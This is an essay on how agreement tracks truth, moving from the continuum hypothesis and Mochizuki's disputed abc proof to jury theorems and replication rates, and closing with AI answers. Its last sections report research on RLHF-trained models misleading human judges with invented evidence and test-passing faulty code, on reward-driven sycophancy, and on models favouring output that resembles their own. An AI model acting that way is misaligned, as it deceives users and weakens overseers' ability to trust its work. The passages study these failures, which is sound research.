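Nobody can settle the continuum hypothesis by testing an example, because a collection of intermediate size would be infinite and the axioms don't supply one. Gödel still thought the hypothesis was simply true or false and that better axioms would show which. Joel David Hamkins, an American set theorist, holds that there are many equally legitimate universes of sets and that the hypothesis is true in some and false in others.

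Suppose mathematicians eventually adopt a new axiom that settles the continuum hypothesis, because it gives them a richer theory of infinite sets. Someone who doubts that sets exist independently of us will find it hard to say what, besides that choice, makes the answer true. The constitutive claim is most plausible here. But one of the candidates Granville mentions, an axiom called Martin's maximum, implies that the hypothesis is false. Mathematicians can choose whether to adopt the axiom, but they can't consistently adopt it and keep the hypothesis.

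### Mochizuki's proof

Mathematicians have disagreed since 2012 about whether Shinichi Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, proved the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and their sum c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so d is 6 and c is larger than d, which is unusual. According to the conjecture, for any ε above zero, only finitely many sums have c greater than d to the power 1 + ε.

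Mochizuki posted four long papers, written largely in terms he had invented, setting out what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory. In March 2018 the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days with him in Kyoto. They then reported a serious gap in the third paper, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, which they thought no small change could fix. Mochizuki answered that they had treated some objects as identical that are distinct in his argument. According to *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, he complained that the only justification he could find for doing so was "I don't see why not". In 2021 his institute's journal published the papers. Mochizuki is its chief editor, but Fukui notes that he was not on the special committee that decided to publish them. Most specialists outside his circle remained unconvinced.

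In February 2025, after a year of preparation, Project LANA, a group of mathematicians that included experts in Lean, began working through the disputed step. In July 2026 the group reported that it had reached no verdict (Project LANA, 2026). Roughly, Mochizuki constructs the same quantity in two ways, one direct and one through a long reconstruction that allows some choices, and he needs the two results to match for at least one of those choices. LANA's members believe that a match would imply Corollary 3.12 and the conjecture, but they have no proof of one. They can't say whether the argument has a gap or they have failed to understand it. They agree with Scholze and Stix that one diagram of the argument breaks down, but they think Mochizuki's intended route avoids the problem.

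In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) describes his attempt to write the step in Lean. In April the code was still "skeletal" and not ready for release. He values Lean partly because its results don't depend on social or political structures. A realist would want a check for the same reason.

Then in December 2026 Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working with Claude, had proved the abc conjecture. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported on 8 December that he had so far released formal statements of the results but not the proofs. If their proof is correct, the conjecture is true, but that wouldn't show that Mochizuki's argument works.

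This poses little difficulty for a realist, who holds that there is a fact about whether infinitely many sums break the limit for some ε, and about whether Corollary 3.12 follows from what comes before it, even if mathematicians disagree. Someone who equates truth with ideal agreement can say that inquiry hasn't finished, and can point to LANA as an attempt to improve the conditions for inquiry.

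Someone who thinks present acceptance makes mathematics true has to say whose acceptance counts. An essay in Inference (2019) describes Mochizuki's supporters as few but very confident. If each group's acceptance makes a truth, the abc conjecture has been a theorem in parts of Kyoto and an open problem in Bonn, where Scholze works, even though it is about whole numbers, which are the same in both cities. If only the majority counts, the conjecture isn't true until most mathematicians accept it, and the supporters are wrong simply because there are too few of them.

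A more careful social view concerns proof rather than truth. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012), soon after Mochizuki's papers appeared, that "proof is a social construct". She meant that nobody has proved a theorem until other mathematicians can readily be convinced of it, and that convincing them is the author's job. By her definition, Mochizuki had not proved the conjecture in 2012 even if every step was valid. That is a sensible rule for giving credit, and it is compatible with realism because an argument can be valid before anyone else follows it.

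This dispute is hardest to explain for Wittgenstein's followers. He remarks in section 240 that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has followed a rule, yet able mathematicians have argued about this step for eight years. One explanation is that the rules are clear but the papers are too hard to read. Another is that parts of the argument are not yet definite enough for the rules to apply. LANA found some evidence for the second explanation. Mochizuki says that certain objects in the argument are "linked". If that means only that they have the same structure, the claim is empty, because any two objects of that kind do. LANA therefore asks for a definition precise enough to write in Lean. Mochizuki and his readers can choose among several definitions, but for each one it is already settled whether the corollary follows.

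## How well agreement tracks truth

Most number theorists have not worked through Mochizuki's papers and base their beliefs about his proof largely on what the few specialists who have say about it. Doctors and engineers rely on other people's judgement in much the same way every day. This requires agreement to be a good sign of truth, but not to make claims true. How good a sign it is depends on how people came to agree.

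### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when a majority is likely to be right. Suppose that an odd number of judges, n, vote on a question with two possible answers, and that each judge is right with the same probability p. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so learning that one judge is wrong gives no information about the others. The probability of exactly k correct votes is then

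C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. Adding this up for every k above n/2 gives the probability that the majority is right. Condorcet's theorem states that if p is more than one half, this probability rises as the group grows and gets as close to certainty as anyone likes.

If three judges vote independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, because on average about 61 of them vote correctly and the number seldom falls below the 51 needed for a majority. But if each of the 101 is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

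Adding judges can also reduce accuracy if the new judges are worse. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time joins a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 79 per cent of the time.

The theorem is of no use to someone who thinks the vote itself makes an answer correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), such theorems require that the correct answer not depend on who votes or how they reach a decision. If the vote made an answer correct, the majority would always be right, however bad the judges were.

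### Shared mistakes

People judging the same question rarely make fully independent errors. A secret ballot stops jurors from influencing each other's votes, but a witness who lies convincingly can still mislead all twelve. Scientists likewise share data, textbooks and methods, so an error in one of these can mislead many of them.

Suppose that on one question in five, all the judges give the same wrong answer, and that on the rest, each judge is right 75 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Each judge is then right 60 per cent of the time overall, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. But the majority can't be right more than 80 per cent of the time, however many judges vote.

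| Number of judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared mistake on one question in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 68% |
| 11 | 75% | 77% |
| 21 | 83% | 79% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

Testing the judges one at a time would produce the same record in both cases. To tell the cases apart, you would have to check whether the judges make mistakes on the same questions. Counting how often they agree isn't enough either. Fukui cites work by Benedikt Löwe showing that you can't tell from measures of agreement between referees whether they judge correctness reliably.

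The 80 per cent ceiling is an instance of a general result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann. Under their assumptions, as the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way.

In the example, a unanimous vote is almost certainly wrong, because about 76 of the 101 judges vote correctly when there is no shared mistake, and all 101 vote wrongly when there is one. This result depends on the invented figures, since good judges also agree unanimously on easy questions. Still, near-unanimity can't measure reliability unless we know something about what produced it.

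### Information cascades

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades, in which agreement can become almost worthless as evidence of truth even when everyone reasons sensibly.

Suppose mathematicians decide one after another whether to rely on a theorem that is equally likely to be true or false. Each has glanced at the proof and formed an impression that is right 60 per cent of the time. They can see what earlier colleagues decided, but not their impressions of the proof.

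1. The first mathematician follows her own impression.
2. The second does the same if his impression matches her decision. If it doesn't, the evidence is balanced, and we can suppose that he follows his own impression.
3. If the first two both rely on the theorem, the third should rely on it too, even if the proof looks bad to her, because two impressions outweigh one.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have done this whatever she thought, so her decision tells him nothing new. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

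The first two people are both wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and both right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If they disagree, their impressions cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The cascade is therefore wrong with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or about 31 per cent. If 101 people with equally reliable impressions voted secretly, the majority would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time.

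When mathematicians rely on a theorem because others have, an outsider may see a hundred independent judgements where there is only about two judgements' worth of information. This can happen when theorems are accepted by citation, because authors often cite a theorem on the strength of earlier citations. So little evidence supports such a cascade that anyone who publishes a good reason for doubt can reverse it.

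### When an informed minority is outvoted

Sometimes the people who know the answer are in the minority. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, though the capital is Harrisburg. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't help, because the two sides were about equally confident.

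Their solution was to also ask people to predict how many others would say "yes". People who believed that Philadelphia was the capital expected nearly everyone to agree with them. People who knew it was Harrisburg expected to be outvoted, since Philadelphia is better known. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore too high, so "no" received more votes than predicted. Prelec and his co-authors choose the answer that gets more votes than predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

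They model each person's answer as a toss of a biased coin, which lands on "yes" 90 per cent of the time if Philadelphia is the capital and 60 per cent of the time if it is not. People know both figures but don't know which situation they are in, so their predictions of the "yes" share average somewhere between the two. If Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual share is 60 per cent, which is lower than predicted, so the method correctly selects "no". A simple majority would select "yes" in both situations.

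Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge. A majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter, as some of the art questions showed. The average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 per cent of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counts that shared knowledge once for each voter.

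Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence people have limits what the method can achieve. It can recover knowledge that a minority already has, but it could not have exposed the gap in Kempe's proof before anyone had noticed it.

### How much an expert verdict should change a belief

Someone who hears that experts have accepted a claim also has to consider how likely the claim was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two:

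P(true | accepted) = P(true) × P(accepted | true) / [P(true) × P(accepted | true) + P(false) × P(accepted | false)].

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose 100 out of 10,000 claims are true, so each has a prior probability of 1 per cent. If experts accept 90 per cent of the true claims and 9 per cent of the false ones, they accept 90 true claims and 891 false ones. An accepted claim is then true with probability 90/981, or about 9 per cent, even though the experts are ten times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one. To raise that probability to about 99 per cent, they would have to be about ten thousand times as likely to accept a true claim, and would then accept about one false claim along with the 90 true ones.

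A prior of 1 per cent may be too high for a stranger's proof of a famous conjecture. For a routine lemma by a careful author, the prior might be 90 per cent, and the weaker verdict would raise it to about 99 per cent. Refereeing of the same quality can therefore be more than enough for one paper and close to useless for another.

Shared mistakes limit this calculation too. Suppose that 1 per cent of false claims would fool every expert in a field. However many experts approve a claim, their approval can't be more than about a hundred times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. If the claim started with a 1 per cent chance of being true, their approval can't raise that chance above about 50 per cent. Adding a different kind of check then helps more than adding any number of experts with the same training. If the new check also passes 1 per cent of false claims, but its mistakes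 are unrelated to the experts', and true claims nearly always pass both, then a true claim is about ten thousand times likelier to pass both than a false one.

### Where acceptance has gone wrong

Nobody has measured these rates for science as a whole, but some famous failures show where the errors came from.

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He cited matching fossils and rock formations on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea, partly because nobody knew of a force that could push continents through the ocean floor. In the 1960s, magnetic patterns in the ocean floor showed that it was spreading, and opinion changed within a few years. Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham, points out in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* that scientists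 later built instruments that could observe the continents moving, which confirmed the new consensus.

Geologists' agreement about continental drift was wrong at first and right by the 1960s. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes showed that opposition to the idea was strongest among American geologists, who shared particular ideas about how to do geology. Wegener had serious defenders in Britain and South Africa. The agreement of the 1960s drew on evidence from magnetism, earthquakes and the ages of rocks, which are unlikely to mislead people in the same way.

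Doctors made a similar mistake about stomach ulcers, which they blamed on acid, and often on stress, for most of the twentieth century. In 1954 the American physician Eddy Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in more than a thousand stomach samples. The stain he used showed bacteria poorly, but his report discouraged others from looking for them. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, saw them with a better stain, and in 1982 he and Barry Marshall grew the bacterium now known as *Helicobacter pylori*. Marshall later drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer.

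A trial that Marshall and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 1988 was better evidence. Over a year, ulcers returned in 84 per cent of the patients who still had the bacterium and 21 per cent of those who had lost it. In 1994, ten years after Marshall and Warren's main paper, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics. That is not very long for a claim that needed clinical trials, although people often tell this as a story about stubborn doctors.

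The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, had a more troubling experience. In 1991 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a paper on higher-dimensional algebraic structures. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that its main result couldn't be true, but he didn't identify the faulty step. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and decided that it didn't apply. For fifteen years mathematicians had two incompatible results, and Voevodsky was sure that his was right until the autumn of 2013.

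Voevodsky had found another error himself around 2000, in a key lemma of an important paper he had written in the early 1990s. Other mathematicians had been relying on the paper and hadn't noticed. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for the original's uses. According to Fukui, Voevodsky's explanation was that hardly anyone checks a trusted author's difficult technical arguments in detail. He spent his last years working on foundations for proofs that computers can check.

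A whole school of mathematicians can share an error. Fukui describes the Italian algebraic geometers who produced celebrated theorems between the 1880s and the 1930s on foundations that later mathematicians judged unsound. David Mumford refuted one of Francesco Severi's assumptions, and Oscar Zariski and André Weil had to rebuild the subject. Granville distinguishes flawed proofs that mathematicians could repair, because the plan was robust, from accepted proofs that were fundamentally wrong. Voevodsky's errors included one of each kind.

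These cases are famous because the accepted view was wrong, so they can't show how often accepted views are wrong. To measure that, researchers have to choose claims without knowing how they will turn out and test them again.

### What happens when researchers repeat studies

The largest recent attempt is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a paper in *Nature* by Andrew Tyner and 291 co-authors, reports replications of 274 positive findings from 164 papers. The papers appeared in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018 and covered subjects from economics to education. A replication succeeded if it found an effect in the same direction that was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a result so extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. By this test, 55.1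 per cent of the findings and 49.3 per cent of the papers replicated.

Small samples are a poor explanation for the failures, because the typical replication was large enough to have a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported. The median effect, measured as a correlation from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

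Publication is a weak form of acceptance, since specialists may never have believed many of these papers. Famous results are a better test. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) studied replications of well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making. The original articles had a median of 1,039 citations, so other researchers had built on them. Sixteen of the 28 findings (57 per cent) replicated. The sample is small and comes from one area of psychology, but it shows no sign that heavy citation had filtered out the weak results.

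A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false. The SCORE researchers applied thirteen definitions of successful replication, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The highest figure came from pooling the old and new data, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information for a firm conclusion either way.

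Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, explain many failed replications without assuming that anyone did anything wrong. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. They estimate that a finding with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has only a 10 to 25 per cent chance of being significant again in a replication of the same size, depending on the field. Results that just pass the 0.05 threshold often do so partly by chance, so they tend to overstate the true effect, and a second study of the same size may easily miss it. In experimental economics, a finding needs a p-value below 0.00006 to have an 80 per cent chance of replicating, and about one in six of the findings they studied meets that standard.

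They also calculate how much a replication should change someone's mind. In experimental economics, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has about a 16 per cent chance of reflecting an effect close to zero. A successful replication cuts this to 2 per cent, because success is very unlikely when there is almost no effect. A failure raises it only to 21 per cent, because a study of that size often fails even when there is an effect.

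Some checks reuse the original data. In one part of SCORE, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers, choosing their own methods, and reached the original conclusion 74 per cent of the time (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). Even repeating the original analysis can be difficult. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that teams could fully reproduce 58.2 per cent of the articles they examined when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4 per cent when they started from the raw data. The articles dated from 2024 and 2025, after a decade of reforms.

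AI has made checks of this kind much easier. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) used a language model to rerun the published code and data for 4,452 economics articles, and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. Many of these discrepancies may not affect the conclusions, so this isn't an error rate for economics. But referees had accepted all these articles, probably without rerunning much of the code.

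### Whether researchers can tell which findings will last

Researchers might privately know which published findings to trust. If so, their considered opinion would be better evidence than publication or citation. A prediction market is one way to test this. People trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, so the price reflects how likely the traders think replication is.

SCORE tried a market and a method called repliCATS, in which small groups discuss a claim before giving estimates. According to *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, the market classified 73 per cent of findings correctly and the discussion groups 68 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. Both were tested against only 37 replications, so the difference between the two methods means little.

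Forecasters also tend to overestimate how often findings replicate. In the study of classic experiments, the market forecast was that 70 per cent would replicate, but only 57 per cent did. Chandrashekar and colleagues note that earlier markets had overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points on average. They conclude that predictions can't replace replications, which are much more informative.

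*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) found no clear advantage for experienced participants over beginners in judging whether claims from papers written early in the pandemic would replicate. Experienced participants classified 61 per cent of the tested claims correctly and beginners 69 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Vu and Faridani used a statistical model and the p-values of the original studies to predict replications more accurately than prediction markets had. The traders in those markets could read the papers, but perhaps they gave too little weight to how weak the evidence was.

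Machines have had mixed results at predicting which findings will replicate. Tyner's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports on a competition for automated forecasts. In the first round, no team beat a baseline that gives every finding a 50 per cent chance of replicating. All fifteen teams beat it in the second round, and eight of fifteen beat it in the third, in 2026.

### The case for trusting consensus

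These results are a reason to distrust single studies, but they don't show that people would do better to judge everything for themselves. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the American philosopher John Hardwig argued that people can't do this. His example was a 99-author physics paper on the lifetime of certain particles. No author had the skills or time to do all the work, so each relied on evidence that only colleagues had examined. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or in such cases only the group knows it. He also thought that a layperson who insists on thinking for herself about a technical question is often less rational than one who defers to experts.

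Checking a claim doesn't remove the need to trust other people. Someone who repeats an experiment still trusts the manufacturers of the instruments and whoever wrote the software. But this shows only that people must trust somebody, not whom they should trust.

In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), Oreskes argues, like Longino, that criticism by a diverse community of experts makes science reliable. She says no single method does so. In an earlier study, she looked at 928 abstracts of scientific papers on climate change and found none that rejected the view that human activity was warming the planet. The scientific failures she discusses fit her account reasonably well, since the American geologists who rejected continental drift were less diverse in outlook than geologists worldwide.

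The philosopher Boaz Miller gives more specific conditions in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013). He thinks we should ask what best explains why experts agree. They might agree because they know the answer, but they might also share an interest or a bias, or simply have been lucky. Miller says that knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold:

- The experts mean the same things by their terms and share standards of evidence, so that their agreement is real.
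- The claim appears to have support from several different kinds of evidence.
- The experts come from varied social backgrounds, so that a common interest or prejudice is unlikely to explain their agreement.

An outsider can use the last two conditions to look for correlated errors. For example, they can find out whether the evidence for a claim comes from one technique or several without being able to judge the evidence itself. The old view of ulcers would have done badly on this test, because the case against bacteria relied heavily on Palmer's samples. The conditions fit mathematics less well, because a theorem may have only one proof, and a socially diverse group of readers can all miss the same gap in it.

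Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, argues that we can identify claims that will last as long as science does without examining the evidence for them. At least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists must be willing to call the claim an established fact, and their community must be large, international and diverse. He says that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. But Oreskes wrote that "scientific truths are perishable". Vickers replies that, taken seriously, this would mean we don't know that the Sun is a star or that smoking causes cancer. Both would tell a layperson to rely on a solid consensus today, but they disagree about whether anyone can promise that it will last.

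Vickers's record is impressive, but it is hard to say how much it proves. Alai reports in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science* that Vickers lists thirty claims or bodies of knowledge that met the criterion long ago and have survived. If they were a random sample, they would be weaker evidence than they look, because a criterion that failed one time in ten would still produce thirty successes in a row about 4 per cent of the time. Vickers would answer that he has searched all of history for a failure and found none. But nobody surveyed the scientists of the past, so a historian has to estimate how many of them agreed, and already knowing which claims turned out to be wrong could bias that estimate.

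Newton's law of gravitation is an obvious test. In 1880 nearly every physicist would presumably have called it an established fact, and Einstein's theory later replaced it. Someone who defends agreement as a guide to truth could exclude the physicists of 1880 as too few and too much alike, but that leaves a much shorter record, mostly from the last hundred years. Newton's law does survive as a very good approximation, but if that makes it "future-proof", then a claim can be future-proof and still be false as its supporters understood it.

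Alai raises a different concern, that scientists may join a growing consensus because others have joined it. Vickers accepts that this bandwagon effect is a possible threat, but argues that science rewards critics, so a claim with real weaknesses would attract more than 5 per cent dissent. Alai says that Vickers does not fully explain why the criterion works and in the end relies on its success so far. If a 95 per cent consensus could arise from copying alone, past success would be a poor guide to the next case. Alai suggests that successful risky predictions can justify such a consensus. For example, Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to predict where astronomers would find Neptune, and was right to within about one degree. A false theory would be unlikely to do that by luck, though Alai admits that such a success may show only that part of the theory is true.

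Agreement is also hard to measure in practice. According to Coda Story, Vickers tried out a survey with a question about the colour of grass. Many academics replied, but they argued about whether colour is a property of the grass or of human perception, so the answers were nearly worthless as data. In 2023 he and his colleagues asked a clearer question, whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. They wrote to 20,085 scientists in twelve countries, and 6,807 answered. A survey like this can work for an old or famous claim, if the people who don't reply think much like those who do.

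Nobody can use this level of agreement to judge a new result. Vickers himself says that scientists reach it only after a huge amount of direct evidence has built up. A proof or experimental finding that an AI system produced last week has no such history, and perhaps no expert readers. Someone has to check it before there can be a consensus worth surveying.

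## What approval, rejection and agreement among models show about AI answers

Checking takes time, so people often judge a new AI answer by quicker signs, such as whether it convinces them, whether an expert dismisses it, or whether a second model gives the same answer. These signs worked fairly well when people wrote the answers. Someone who could write a persuasive proof usually knew some mathematics, and two people trained in different places made somewhat different mistakes. It isn't obvious that either is true of language models.

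### Training on approval

Human approval has the clearest problem, because developers train models to win it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will like, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Nobody in this process has to know whether an answer is right. The training improves the model if the people comparing answers can tell which are right. Otherwise, a wrong answer that looks right scores as well as a right one.

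In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models. The first model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. 35 people judged whether its choices were right, with three minutes for each. The second wrote short programs, and ten students judged whether they worked, with ten minutes for each. The judges saw answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments.

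| Task | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. After RLHF, the story model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less. The programming model had been rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and the students also tended to write a few simple tests. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote. Running a program is normally a good independent check, but it is much less independent if the model that wrote the program was trained on similar tests.

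The story results are weaker than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found in the code that the training had cut the stories short. They estimated that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the stories. Training like this can only teach a model to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave it and the reward model the full stories, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the human judging or rerun the programming task, where the training had also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen told them that the reward model lacked the stories because human judges in earlier research had not seen them in full either.

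The study suggests what happens when the people or programs giving the reward can't find out what is true. This situation is unusual in reading comprehension but common in research, where a rater may have no way to check a new result. The study doesn't show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each possible answer as follows:

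new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward).

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how strongly the training favours high rewards. Suppose a user says something false, and before training the model would agree 30 per cent of the time and correct the user 70 per cent. If agreeing earns one more unit of reward than correcting, agreement rises to about 54 per cent when β is 1 and 76 per cent when β is 2. If correcting earns the extra unit, agreement falls to about 14 per cent when β is 1.

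To test whether real reward models score agreement or correction higher, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which a user had pushed for a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates made agreement with the mistake more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. Training on approval therefore often favours the truth, but users can't tell whether it did for their own question.

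In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was too flattering to be reliable, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Asking a model to think again is a poor safeguard. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers, although it contains no information about the subject. When a model changes its answer because a user seems doubtful, the change is evidence about the user's doubt as much as about the answer.

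A better remedy is to reward correctness directly where a program can measure it. When Wen and colleagues did this, the models gave more correct answers, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Well-written proofs

Mathematicians could once judge a proof partly by how it was written. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao said that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". An editor could once set aside many hopeless submissions after a page or two and seldom lose a good one. Now a hopeless proof can have the vocabulary, layout and confident tone of a good one.

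Tao adds that a proof can be too smooth. Human authors tend to leave traces of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. A model may present the hardest step as smoothly as the routine ones.

The philosophers Tanswell and Berg argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that AI proofs are harder to check than human ones. Mathematicians who read a colleague's proof often look at the overall plan and concentrate on the steps where people tend to make mistakes. Tanswell and Berg think that a language model can go wrong anywhere, including in routine passages where no competent mathematician would. They also expect checking to become harder as models improve, because people are bad at staying alert for rare errors. That is plausible, but readers won't necessarily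 accept more false proofs. If a model makes a tenth as many errors and readers miss twice as large a share of them, the number they miss still falls to a fifth of what it was.

### When models agree

The easiest way to look for agreement is to ask one model the same question many times and take its most common answer. Wang and colleagues introduced this method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), and it raised one Google model's score on school mathematics problems from about 57 to 74 per cent. The method can work even if the model is usually wrong. If the model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each of four wrong answers 15 per cent of the time, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common after enough repetitions.

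But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time and the right one 40 per cent, asking it many times makes the wrong answer almost certain to win the vote. Chen and colleagues found in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) that extra votes improved results on easy questions and worsened them on hard ones. The vote measures how consistent a model is, and a model can be consistently wrong. Voting is even less useful for proofs, because if someone asks a model ten times to prove a statement, all ten attempts will probably end with that statement, whether or not the steps before it are valid.

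Checking an answer with different models should help if they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that they often made the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

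Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model answers 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they choose at random among the wrong options, they are both right 64 per cent of the time and agree on a wrong answer 1.3 per cent of the time, so about 2 in every 100 agreements are wrong. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong 12 per cent of the time, and that when both are wrong they give the same answer 60 per cent of the time, as in Kim's data. They are then both right 72 per cent of the time and agree on a wrong answer 7.2 per cent of the time, so about 9 in every 100 agreements are wrong. Their agreement is still useful evidence, since either model alone is wrong 20 times in 100. But a third and fourth model of the same kind would add less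 evidence than independent models would, for the same reason that shared mistakes limit Condorcet's juries.

Developers also use models to grade each other's work. Goel and colleagues found that a model grading others gave higher scores to those whose mistakes resembled its own. The research group Epoch AI tried recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in November 2026 that the models preferred their own output to better human work. When a model approves its own proof, or one by a closely related model, it may be missing a gap that was also missed when the proof was written.

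When several models all reject a proof, some of the rejections may not be judgments of the proof at all. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which three models, Gemini, GPT and Claude, judged a proof that another model claimed to have found. The record showed three rejections. Gemini and GPT had found faults in the mathematics, but Claude had returned only a software error, which the system recorded as a rejection. Someone who looked only at the totals would have counted that error as a third judgment against the proof. The proof was in fact wrong, and the two rejections that gave reasons were enough to cast doubt on it.

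### Rejecting an answer without checking it

A reviewer for a number theory journal declined Hiroki Fukui's sixty-page paper on magic squares because proofs of that kind nearly always fail. The paper claimed that no three-by-three magic square has nine different square numbers as entries. It argued by induction on the number of distinct primes that divide the entries and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Fukui later found exactly where the proof failed. Lean accepted the cases with up to two such primes, but the step to more primes did not work.

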